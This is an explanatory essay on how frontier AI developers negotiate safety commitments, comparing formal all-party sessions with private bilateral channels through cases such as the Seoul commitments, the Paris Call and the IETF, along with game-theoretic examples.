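# Private Bilateral Talks and Formal All-Party Sessions in Negotiations Among AI Developers

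## What AI developers negotiate and the formats they use

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investment. Since 2023 they have also negotiated with one another over safety, often with governments taking part. Some talks are formal sessions with every party present, and others are private conversations between two or three companies. The format affects who hears an offer and how much outsiders can later learn about whether the companies kept to it.

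Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for safety work, in July 2023, TIME reported. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a subcommittee hearing that its core mission is to bring leading developers together on safety and security.

### Commitments, access and information

Safety commitments are promises a developer makes about its own conduct. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a common list of them, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The strictest clause, in paragraph IV, has each signatory promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below thresholds it has set beforehand.

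Evaluation access is permission for an outside party to test a model on stated terms, which cover the model version, which safeguards are switched on, what the tester must keep confidential and what it may publish. In a September 2026 post included in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". His promise covered only Anthropic. Developers have to bargain over access once they want it from each other. For example, Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports Musk's proposal that competing laboratories test one another's models before release.

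Safety information is what a developer has learned about flaws in its models, attacks on them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Under paragraph VII of the Seoul text, companies may keep sensitive details from the public but should share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Developers also share safety information with one another, and the Forum's members signed an agreement to do so in March 2025.

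A promise to test longer before release costs the company that makes it but benefits everyone, including its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that six developers are each considering an extra month of testing. A developer that tests loses 10 units in delayed sales but gives each of the six, including itself, a benefit of 3, because a serious accident at one company would damage trust in all of them. A developer that tests alone ends up 7 worse off. If all six test, each gains 18 and loses 10, so it ends up 8 better off. But if only five test, the sixth ends up 15 better off, which is more than the 8 it would gain by testing too.

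That sixth developer is a holdout, a party that stays out or delays in order to profit from the others' commitments or get better terms. A conditional commitment, which binds only if named other parties make it too, removes that profit. If the six promises bind only together, a refusal leaves everyone with zero, so the sixth developer does better by signing and taking its 8. But the other five must be willing to give up the whole deal if the sixth refuses, and the sixth may doubt that they are, because a deal among five would still leave each signer 5 ahead.

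Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' view that a company slowing down alone would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want rules that bind all of them at the same time and a neutral party to verify compliance. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, quoted a New York Times account by Jasmine Sun in which some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that OpenAI would do the same, and Amodei shut the suggestion down. He has since asked for legislation, which would not require his rivals' agreement. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*, described his call for state and federal measures that would work as speed limits on the most advanced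 systems. American law would bind his American competitors at once, though a developer in China could carry on as before.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputes the premise, arguing, according to Fladgate, that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If so, a developer in the example would itself gain more than 10 from the extra month, and no agreement would be necessary. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, seems less sure. Nolan reported that Zhao was among more than 1,200 employees who signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, although it did not yet ask any company to slow down.

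A developer can give access and information to one rival and refuse them to another. Two companies can therefore agree to test each other's models without a third company's consent. A competitor who tests a model sees its weaknesses and may learn something about how its developer works. Companies outside the trade get nothing from it directly, and they may be behind if the participants' practices later become the standard for everyone.

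A negotiator can also attach a reward of this kind to a safety commitment, so that parties who stay out miss the reward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed something similar for countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarizes his proposal as a US-led international forum that would certify them and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage for compliance. Critics in the same article feared that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams that certification requires.

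### Four properties of a format

"Private bilateral" and "formal multilateral" each combine four properties that can vary separately: the number of parties, confidentiality, formality and whether a facilitator is present. Confidentiality may cover only the content of the talks or their existence as well. Formality means features such as an agenda, a decision rule, a record or a signed text. A facilitator is a person or body that runs the process, carries messages or drafts text, but cannot impose an outcome.

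An all-party session, in these terms, is a scheduled meeting of every negotiating party with a common agenda, a decision rule and usually a record. In a confidential bilateral channel, two parties talk and keep the content, and sometimes the existence, of their talks from the others. Small-group talks are private talks among more than two of the parties but fewer than all. The AI industry has produced examples of several combinations:

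| Case | Parties | Confidentiality | Formality | Convenor or facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | Public text | Written commitments with a deadline | UK and South Korean governments |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | 2 companies | Private until the companies published results | Terms not public | None known |
| Talks on a standards body, 2026 | 3 companies | Private at first; OpenAI then confirmed them | No agreed text known | None known |
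| Forum information sharing, from 2025 | 6 companies | Existence public, contents confidential | Signed agreement | The Forum |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies, 6 governments, 4 civil-society groups | Public text | Signed declaration | French presidency |

The talks on a standards body involved Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so they were neither bilateral nor all-party. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, citing unnamed sources, reports that they had begun before Amodei called publicly for coordination on 12 September 2026. Three days later OpenAI confirmed the work on the record, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The existence of the talks had gone from secret to public within a week, though outsiders can learn little from such a confirmation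 about who offered what.

Formal rules can be secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House framework for reviewing frontier models that the large companies had read but the public had not. The preview largely left out open-source developers, who release their models for others to run and modify. Two-party exchanges can be informal. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of a developer voluntarily briefing a government agency on a new capability, sometimes as part of an ongoing exchange. One organisation can also use different levels of confidentiality. The Forum, whose members exchange threat information in private, has invited public comment until 21 December 2026 on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades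 AI jailbreaks*.

The facilitator's column in the table is the least clear-cut, because a government that convenes companies can host a meeting and circulate a draft but can also legislate, and the companies know that. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, has tried to keep the two roles apart. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to work with developers on common practices and said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. King Charles, who convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in September 2026, has no power to impose requirements on them. Convening meetings is only part of a facilitator's work.

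Much of the rest concerns reservation points, the worst terms each party would still accept. Suppose developer A would delay each release by up to five weeks if developer B did the same, and B would sign a deal only if the delay were at least three weeks. Both would accept any delay from three to five weeks. Neither wants to reveal its limit, though, because if A admits to five, B can hold out for five. In a caucus, a private meeting between the facilitator and one party, A can give its true figure in confidence. After hearing B separately, the facilitator can tell both that a deal is possible without disclosing either number. Both must trust the facilitator for this to work, and A may understate its limit even in a caucus.

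### What counts as progress

Talks among developers have made progress to the extent that the parties have agreed on a text, the text is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a party is complying, it covers the parties whose conduct matters, and those parties carry it out.

The Seoul commitments pass the test of agreement and do well on coverage, since the signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They do worse on specificity, because each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Delivery is partly easy to check, because each company had promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it would identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers. A company that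 adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent, though these percentages depend on the graders' own criteria. The paper also found many promises too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them, which is a more basic problem than the low scores.

President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security at a remote meeting on 9 November 2026. The official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and ways of shutting systems down, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.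 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not.

Like the Seoul text, the Paris text is not specific enough. The French presidency's communiqué had no timetable or sanctions, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, did not sign, although a soft text might be expected to attract more signatures. It is hard to say whether they are holdouts in the strict sense, staying out in the hope of profiting from the others' restraint. They may instead object to the text or prefer another forum, and Google was helping to plan the standards body at the same time. It is too early to tell whether the signatories will keep their commitments.

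### Limits of the evidence

Published texts and on-record statements show the outcomes of talks among developers but seldom who conceded what. For those details, the public depends on journalists with unnamed sources or on the companies' own accounts. Private talks that failed may have left no trace, so the known cases probably make confidential channels look more successful than they are. Some signed terms are also unpublished. According to a comment on an online discussion forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the full information-sharing agreement is not public, so its enforcement, if any, is unknown.

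Even for open events, reports can differ on how many companies were involved. Libnanews counted seven companies taking part in the Paris Call, while Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report of a Canadian government statement, listed ten whose leaders signed. Both counts may be right, since a company can sign without attending.

The larger gap is that no known public record shows a standing process among AI developers in which a facilitator alternates all-party sessions with confidential bilateral channels, though one could exist in secret. The Forum comes nearest, with permanent staff and a fixed membership, but xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. To judge how well such a process would work, researchers have to study its parts separately and draw on diplomacy and bargaining experiments to see how they fit together. Inferences from diplomacy need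 particular care because a private bargain between two companies, unlike one between two foreign ministries, may break competition law. When Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, Fladgate reported.

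## How a formal all-party session works

Frontier developers are not known to have published minutes of a formal session among themselves. The steps are easier to follow in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of rules for model developers. The EU's AI Office began drafting it with outside participants in 2024. A regulator ran the process and many participants were not developers, but it went through most stages of a formal session in public.

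### From invitation to announcement

The convenor first chooses whom to invite. Nearly 1,000 people attended the Code's opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They came from AI developers, companies that build on their models, universities and civil-society groups. Inviting fewer people makes a session easier to run, but it gives the companies left out a reason to contest the result. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were planning their standards body, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, objected over who would write the rules and who could participate, as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported.

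The convenor also sets the agenda. According to the European Commission, the AI Office divided the Code into four topics and gave each a working group chaired by independent experts. An agenda limits the possible trades, since a company can't give way on one subject in return for a concession on another that nobody is discussing.

The parties then state their opening positions. For the Code, the chairs received these partly through a written consultation and a workshop for model developers. According to the European Commission, the chairs used this material to write the first draft. Participants therefore criticised one document instead of defending rival drafts, a method facilitators call a single negotiating text.

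Most of the detailed work happens in the working groups, because a full session is too large to edit sentences. In the week of 18 November 2024, the Code's working groups met to discuss the first draft. Participants commented aloud, questioned the chairs and answered the chairs' questions through polls. The full session then heard a summary. The European Commission reported that the chairs also received 354 written submissions on that draft. Developers, unlike other participants, could also discuss the text with the chairs in separate workshops.

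A decision rule determines when a draft becomes an agreement. Under unanimity every party must accept it, and under majority voting the losers are supposed to go along. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses "rough consensus" instead. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) described how participants hum for or against a proposal to avoid counting votes, though he warned that the IETF's practice was drifting towards majority rule. *Rough consensus was built for protocols not property*, published by BTW Media, explained that the group has to deal with each objection on its merits but need not satisfy every objector. The choice of rule matters less for voluntary safety commitments, because a company that loses a vote can refuse to sign. Any text meant to cover everyone therefore needs everyone's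 consent.

A formal session ends with a record and an announcement. On 3 December 2026 US officials met all six companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House in September. The public record of the meeting is a White House statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarised. According to the statement, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, dates that outsiders can check.

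### Seeing the others commit

Some developers may be willing to hold back only if their rivals do. OpenAI's safety policy contains a version of this condition, allowing the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI also said in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

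Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. In the following example, with invented payoffs, developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or race:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If B races, A does better by racing. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, although both developers prefer the first. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back gives A an average of 4*p*, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A should therefore hold back only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

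Developer A may race even if it knows that developer B would like both of them to hold back, because B will hold back only if it is confident that A will too. So A has to consider what B believes about A's intentions, which depends on what B thinks A believes about B. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Two developers who promise restraint aloud in the same room make their promises common knowledge at once.

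The same result is harder to get in private when there are more parties. Suppose three developers will each hold back only if both of the others do. B and C can each privately promise A that they will hold back, but A does not hear what they tell each other. If C sounded doubtful to B, B may race, and A would be wrong to rely on B's promise. Six developers would need 15 separate conversations to cover every pair, and each company would miss ten of them. In an all-party session, every company hears each promise and can see who else is listening.

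Promises in a session can still be false. In the table, if A races, it gets 3 when B holds back and 2 when B races too. A developer that plans to race therefore has a reason to promise restraint, and its rivals know this. They have more reason to believe the promise if they would see it broken and breaking it would harm the developer.

Holding back would also have to be the best reply to a rival's restraint, and researchers disagree about whether it is. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) cites a 2019 argument that developers who want good outcomes face a prisoner's dilemma whenever responsible development costs extra. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. The example of six developers and an extra month of testing had this structure, so seeing five rivals commit gives the sixth no reason to follow.

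Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that whether firms race depends on how large the risk is. In their model, two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone). At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the table.

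A simple case of the model shows what risk of disaster counts as high. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Profit therefore grows at α − β if both firms race at full speed, and at *g*(α − β) if both pace themselves to match safety research, which moves at a fraction *g* of full speed. Racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, so both firms do at least as well by pacing if a constant risk of disaster is at least that large. If α − β is 20 per cent a year and *g* is one half, the threshold is a risk of about 10 per cent a year. This compares only joint racing with joint pacing, and one firm may still be tempted to pull ahead alone.

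*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern under different assumptions. In its analysis, two players either always develop safely or never do, and unsafe players risk losing their winnings. When that risk is below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe, and when it is above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria. The exact limits depend on the chosen payoffs, but the range in which assurance could help is wide.

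A session does less to reveal what companies are building. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Even after hearing each other's promises in the same room, companies need evaluation access or some other form of inspection to detect hidden capabilities.

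Companies can also make promises common knowledge without meeting. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another, according to an Axios article reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Each could see that the others favoured restraint, but they had not agreed on what to restrain. Amodei wanted independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. A session would have had to produce a single text, though that would not have satisfied Amodei, who wanted a legal mandate.

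### Guarded positions and weak texts

The openness that makes promises credible can also make bargaining harder. Delegates speak to their rivals, to any government in the room and, through the announcement, to their own staff and investors. A company that has rejected a proposal in front of all these people can't accept it later without appearing to back down. It may therefore open with a position that its supporters will like and defend it for longer than it would in private. No known study has measured this effect among AI developers, but their audiences do want different things. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, according to the Axios article that Ya Libnan reproduced. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups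 can't. If Anthropic proposed a strict pause in a formal session, it would almost certainly encourage those employees and provoke critics like Sacks.

Admitting a weakness in front of rivals is also risky. A developer that describes a flaw in its safeguards may help the others fix theirs, but they can also tell customers about it. The timing of a developer's work can be just as sensitive. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and a competitor that learned of such a delay in advance could plan a launch around it. OpenAI acknowledged in its November statement that relevant data can be competitively sensitive. Reluctance to share such information should harm talks about safety information more than talks about shared rules, because companies can agree on a testing period without revealing any flaw in a model.

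Under unanimity, the least willing party can also determine how strict the text is. Suppose six developers would accept at most 90, 60, 60, 45, 30 and 14 days of testing before each release. The longest period all six would accept is 14 days, or 84 days in total if each releases one model. The other five could agree on 30 days each, or 150 in total. But if some of them will delay releases only if every rival does, the agreement may fail without the sixth. They could make the text bind only when all six sign, but that wouldn't make the sixth accept a longer testing period.

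Negotiators can also keep a demanding number but weaken the verb. The White House statement of 3 December said that the companies "will aim to" have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. This is weaker than the promise to hire an auditor, because a company that misses the date can still claim to have kept its word. The public can't tell whether a reluctant company asked for the wording or an official chose it.

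### The odds of unanimous agreement

If each party independently accepts a text with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them accept is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, for three parties and 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, for six. For sixteen parties, the number of companies that accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024, it is less than 3 per cent. Six parties would have an even chance of agreement if each accepted with a probability of about 0.89.

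All sixteen companies accepted at Seoul, so this calculation probably misses something about how companies decide. One factor it leaves out is that they respond to the same events. Suppose there is an even chance of a serious AI accident shortly before the session. Each of six developers accepts with probability 0.95 if the accident happens and 0.65 if it doesn't, so the average is still 0.8. The chance that all six accept is then about 41 per cent instead of 26.

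Developers also respond to one another. In an assurance game each acceptance makes the next more likely, and in the extreme case where all six always give the same answer, the chance of agreement is 80 per cent. But if a developer holds out, becoming more likely to refuse once the others have accepted, the chance can fall below 26 per cent, even to zero. The 0.8 figure is therefore little help in predicting whether a session will reach agreement unless one also knows how the parties' answers depend on each other.

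Redrafting changes the probability that each party accepts. If the chairs find out why parties object and raise each one's chance of accepting from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance that all six accept doubles from about 26 to 53 per cent. However, a change that wins over one party may put off others. If five developers would each accept a draft with probability 0.95 and the sixth with only 0.2, the chance of agreement is about 15 per cent. A weaker draft that raises the sixth to 0.8 and lowers the rest to 0.85 has a chance of about 35 per cent. But if the rest fall to 0.7 because the text no longer achieves its purpose, the chance is 13 per cent, lower than with the original draft.

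Putting the same text to the parties again would achieve much less, since a company with a settled objection will refuse it every time and may even gain by doing so. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, analysed bargaining in which parties can neither compensate each other nor compromise on substance, so each waits for the others to give up. They found that allowing a neutral participant to break the deadlock can improve the outcome, even if that participant doesn't know which proposal is best.

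### Rival firms in internet standards committees

The IETF is a rare case in which researchers can measure how commercial rivalry affects a committee that works by consensus. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied its output over a period when the internet turned from an academic network into a business. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from roughly 50 per cent in 1993 to over 80 per cent by 2001.

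Simcoe's 2010 manuscript of the article covers 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analyses the 2,601 that were revised at least once. He measured commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, his name for the percentage of internet domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to dot-com or dot-net organisations. A high percentage suggests that the group's work affects products that firms already sell or plan to sell.

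Commercial groups may deal with harder technical problems than academic groups, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. Simcoe instead compared how commercial interest affects two kinds of IETF publication. Official standards can create winners and losers. Informational documents go through the same process but don't carry the IETF's endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. If commercial interest slows only the standards, conflict is a more likely cause than technical difficulty.

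Standards took an average of 774 days, and informational documents took 595. In Simcoe's main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an informational document, which implies a delay of nearly eight months for a 30-point rise. Other versions of the comparison gave 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The effect was strongest for applications and data transport, where firms were innovating fastest. Simcoe could not assign drafts to the two tracks at random, and authors may have moved disputed proposals to the informational one, but the finding held when he corrected for this.

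He explained the delay with a model in which every committee member sponsors its own design and adoption needs unanimous consent. Some delay is useful, because the designs improve while the members argue. Members wait too long only if the winner gains privately from having its own design chosen and would also lose more by compensating the losers than they would gain. For example, the winner might give up something worth 10 to it but only 4 to a loser. In the main estimate, standards with academic or non-profit authors faced about five months of additional delay, though this result was less certain. Perhaps those authors had less to offer large firms in return.

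Both conditions probably hold among AI developers. A company gains if the common safety standard matches what it already does, and competition law limits what it can offer a rival in return for consent. Simcoe suggested that his argument could apply to certification programmes and codes of conduct. His model also implies that the problem may be worse in a small group, because each member's proposal is more likely to win.

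The estimate of 7.8 days does not apply to negotiations among AI developers. Firms want to follow an internet standard once others have adopted it, since their products would otherwise be incompatible. A developer that skips a promised safety test loses no compatibility and may release its model sooner. Simcoe chose to study technical standards partly because they avoid this enforcement problem, and he noted that in other settings conflict might lead to poor compliance or competing standards instead of delay. The IETF also faced few competing forums, while AI developers can choose among several, including the Paris Call and the planned standards body.

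A quick agreement is therefore a poor sign that developers have settled their differences. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's first public call for coordination, far less time than an average internet standard took. But it was voluntary, so the companies could leave out enforcement and sign quickly without resolving any disagreement about it.

AI developers might reduce the conflict by using two tracks, as the IETF does. They could publish a method for testing models before they negotiate over whether everyone must use it. The IETF once published a method for managing network congestion as an experiment, without endorsing it, and the ideas later returned as a proposed standard. Developers would still have to bargain over the obligation, but by then they would have some experience of what the tests cost and which companies they favour.

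## How a confidential bilateral channel works

A confidential bilateral channel lets two developers test an idea out of view of the rivals, officials and investors who follow formal sessions. No frontier developer appears to have published an inside account of such a negotiation, so this section uses two invented developers, A and B, to illustrate the stages. Real talks may skip or repeat some of them.

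### From first contact to disclosure

A channel begins when someone with authority at company A contacts a counterpart at company B. Before they discuss anything of substance, they agree on who else may know about the talks, what they may write down and whether either company may use what it learns if the talks fail. They agree on this first because neither company can take back what it has told the other.

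The two developers then make exploratory offers. For example, A might ask what B would do if A delayed a release for more testing. Asking does not commit A to anything, and if B shows no interest, A can drop the idea without anyone else seeing it back down. In an all-party session, rivals could treat the same question as an offer and start bargaining from it.

Because the two companies set their own agenda, they can also trade across issues. Suppose B has found a way around its own model's safeguards that it hasn't yet fixed, and suspects that it works on A's model too. Telling A would leave B 3 units worse off, since A could use the information against it, but would leave A 8 units better off. B would also like more time to test its next model but fears that A will launch first. Delaying A's launch would leave A 4 units worse off and B 9 better off. Neither company would do its part without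 getting something in return. If both do their parts, A ends up 4 units better off and B 6. Their lawyers might still forbid this trade, because competition law limits what rivals may agree about their launches.

B would be unlikely to describe the flaw to a full session. If B loses 3 units for each rival that hears about it, B loses 15 by telling five rivals, and the trade leaves it 6 worse off instead of 6 better off. A wouldn't announce to all its competitors that its launch date could move. In private, a company may also admit that it expects to miss a public deadline or that its safety staff disagree with its management. But A and B are still rivals, and B has a reason to hide how badly it wants the delay.

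If the offers are compatible, the companies draft an understanding. It covers what each will do and by when, what happens if a third company refuses to join, and what they may tell others. They may leave it unsigned, which makes it easier both to reach and to abandon.

Once two developers reach an understanding, they can keep it secret, publish all or part of it, or take it to an all-party session as a joint proposal. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the European Commission negotiated separately with each vaccine manufacturer and announced how many doses it had secured, but kept the specific terms confidential (Münster and Reisinger, 2026). Two developers could likewise announce that they test each other's models without publishing the flaws they find. If the talks fail, one developer may leave with knowledge of the other's flaw while the other has gained nothing, so cautious companies exchange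 minor secrets first.

### Why negotiators posture when others watch

Negotiators posture when they take a harder line than they think will get the best deal, to impress their constituents. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) uses a game-theoretic model to compare open-door bargaining, which constituents can watch, with closed-door bargaining, where they see only the outcome. Constituents can't be sure that their negotiator shares their interests, and the negotiator knows more than they do about which concessions are necessary. When constituents are watching, the negotiator can show loyalty by taking a tough position, even if it makes a breakdown more likely.

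The following numbers, which are not from Stasavage's paper, show how the incentive arises. A's board thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its negotiator shares its priorities. A loyal negotiator concedes only when necessary, which is 40 per cent of the time, and a disloyal one always concedes. If the board sees a concession, it should lower its estimate of the negotiator's loyalty to about 48 per cent (0.28 divided by 0.58). If it sees a refusal, it can be certain of the negotiator's loyalty. A loyal negotiator who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to refuse even a necessary concession. Once loyal negotiators regularly refuse necessary concessions, any concession looks disloyal and the pressure to refuse grows.

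When talks are private, the board sees only that A and B have agreed on, say, three weeks of testing. It can't tell which side conceded, so the negotiator gains nothing by posturing and can make the concession. But outsiders also lose evidence about whether the person bargaining for them gave away too much or disloyally pursued some other goal. In talks among AI developers, this hurts the public more than the board, since directors can ask for a private briefing.

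Stasavage found support for his hypotheses in eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and in a recent dispute over whether the EU's Council of Ministers should deliberate in public. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but a company's negotiator may care less about a public reputation than politicians, who answer to voters.

Other models also predict tougher bargaining in the open, for different reasons. Fingleton and Raith, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, assumed that negotiators want to seem good at judging what the other side will accept. In their model, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when their principals are watching. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents who watch the talks can end them after a rejected offer. The other side is therefore less likely to reject offers, so the constituents' negotiator can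 demand more.

The reason for the toughness matters when a company decides whether to talk in private. Private talks remove an obstacle to agreement if the toughness is only a display, but they may reduce the company's leverage if it comes from a real threat to end the talks. For example, a developer whose employees might revolt over a weak safety deal could use the threat of a revolt to get a stronger one, provided its rival believes that the employees will find out the proposed terms.

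### Whom to approach first

A developer that wants several companies to agree can open one private channel after another, but it must choose the order. Münster and Reisinger cite the negotiation scholar Sebenius (1996) on whether to start with the "easier" or the "harder" party.

Which company A should approach first depends on how the second company reacts to the first one joining. Suppose B has an 80 per cent chance of joining if A approaches it first, and C has a 30 per cent chance. In an assurance game, where each company is more willing to join if the other does, B's acceptance might raise C's chance to 70 per cent, while C's acceptance might raise B's to 90 per cent. Starting with B then gives a 56 per cent chance of getting both, compared with 27 per cent for starting with C. But if C is a holdout whose chance drops to 20 per cent once B has joined, starting with B gives only a 16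 per cent chance, which is lower than the 27 per cent for starting with C, so A should talk to C first.

The order of the talks also affects the terms. *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* models an organiser that negotiates with two companies in turn, where each deal also affects the company outside it. In the model, the total gain is highest if the organiser starts with the stronger bargainer. During the first deal, the organiser considers the second company's interests only as far as it expects to profit from the second deal, and it profits more from a deal with a weak bargainer. Leaving the weak bargainer until last therefore gives the organiser more reason to shape the first deal with both companies in mind.

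An organiser that cares only about its own profit chooses this order when the deals harm outsiders, but often chooses the worse order when the deals benefit them. Safety commitments mostly benefit outsiders, so a developer leading the talks may prefer an order that is good for itself but bad for the group.

It may also gain by hiding the order in which it negotiates. In *Fooling all of the people some of the time*, Noe and Wang (2004) analysed a buyer who negotiates confidentially with several sellers. If the sellers' goods are highly complementary, so that each is worth much more with the others, the buyer can do better by choosing the order at random and keeping it secret than by negotiating in public.

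A simple example shows how bilateral talks can work. Developer A wants a testing arrangement that is worth 100 to it, but only if both B and C take part. A meets each of them once, and a coin toss at each meeting decides who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If A makes the offer, the other developer will take part without payment.

If everyone knows the order, the second company can demand the full 100 when it makes the offer, because A can't recover what it has already promised the first. So A expects to keep only 50 on average from the second meeting. The first company knows this and demands 50 when it makes the offer. After both meetings, A keeps 25 on average.

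If neither company knows whether it meets A first or second, demanding 100 is risky, because A will refuse if it has another meeting to come. The highest demand that A would accept in either meeting is about 67. After giving up 67 in the first meeting, A has an even chance of keeping 100 or 33 in the second, which is 67 on average. So each company asks for 67 when it makes the offer. A gives up an average of 67 in total and keeps 33, which is 8 more than when everyone knows the order.

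This extra gain comes entirely out of B's and C's shares, since all three companies reach an agreement either way. The trick also works only if B and C don't tell each other about their talks, which may be hard to ensure in a small industry. Noe and Wang found that the best amount of uncertainty for the buyer is smaller when the sellers' combined bargaining power is greater, so a developer facing two strong rivals should expect less from the trick.

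### Experiments on who may talk to whom

Laboratory experiments can vary the channels while leaving the rest of a negotiation unchanged. In *How communication links influence coalition bargaining*, Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn (2003) limited who could communicate with whom in three-person negotiations over a coalition. Agranov and Tergiman (2014) later wrote, in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, that participants chose among fixed divisions of a sum that depended on who joined. The limits strongly affected the outcome, in ways theory did not always predict, and participants tended to make offers in private. The results suggested that people with weaker alternatives would benefit from tighter limits, perhaps because open competition helps whoever the others most want as a partner.

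In another coalition experiment, Diermeier, Swaab and colleagues (2008) found that restricting communication undermined trust and made outcomes less efficient. They reasoned that bargainers can't bind themselves to preliminary agreements, so they have to rely on talk to make those agreements credible. Forcing developers to deal only in pairs could therefore deprive them of some of the reassurance that an all-party session provides.

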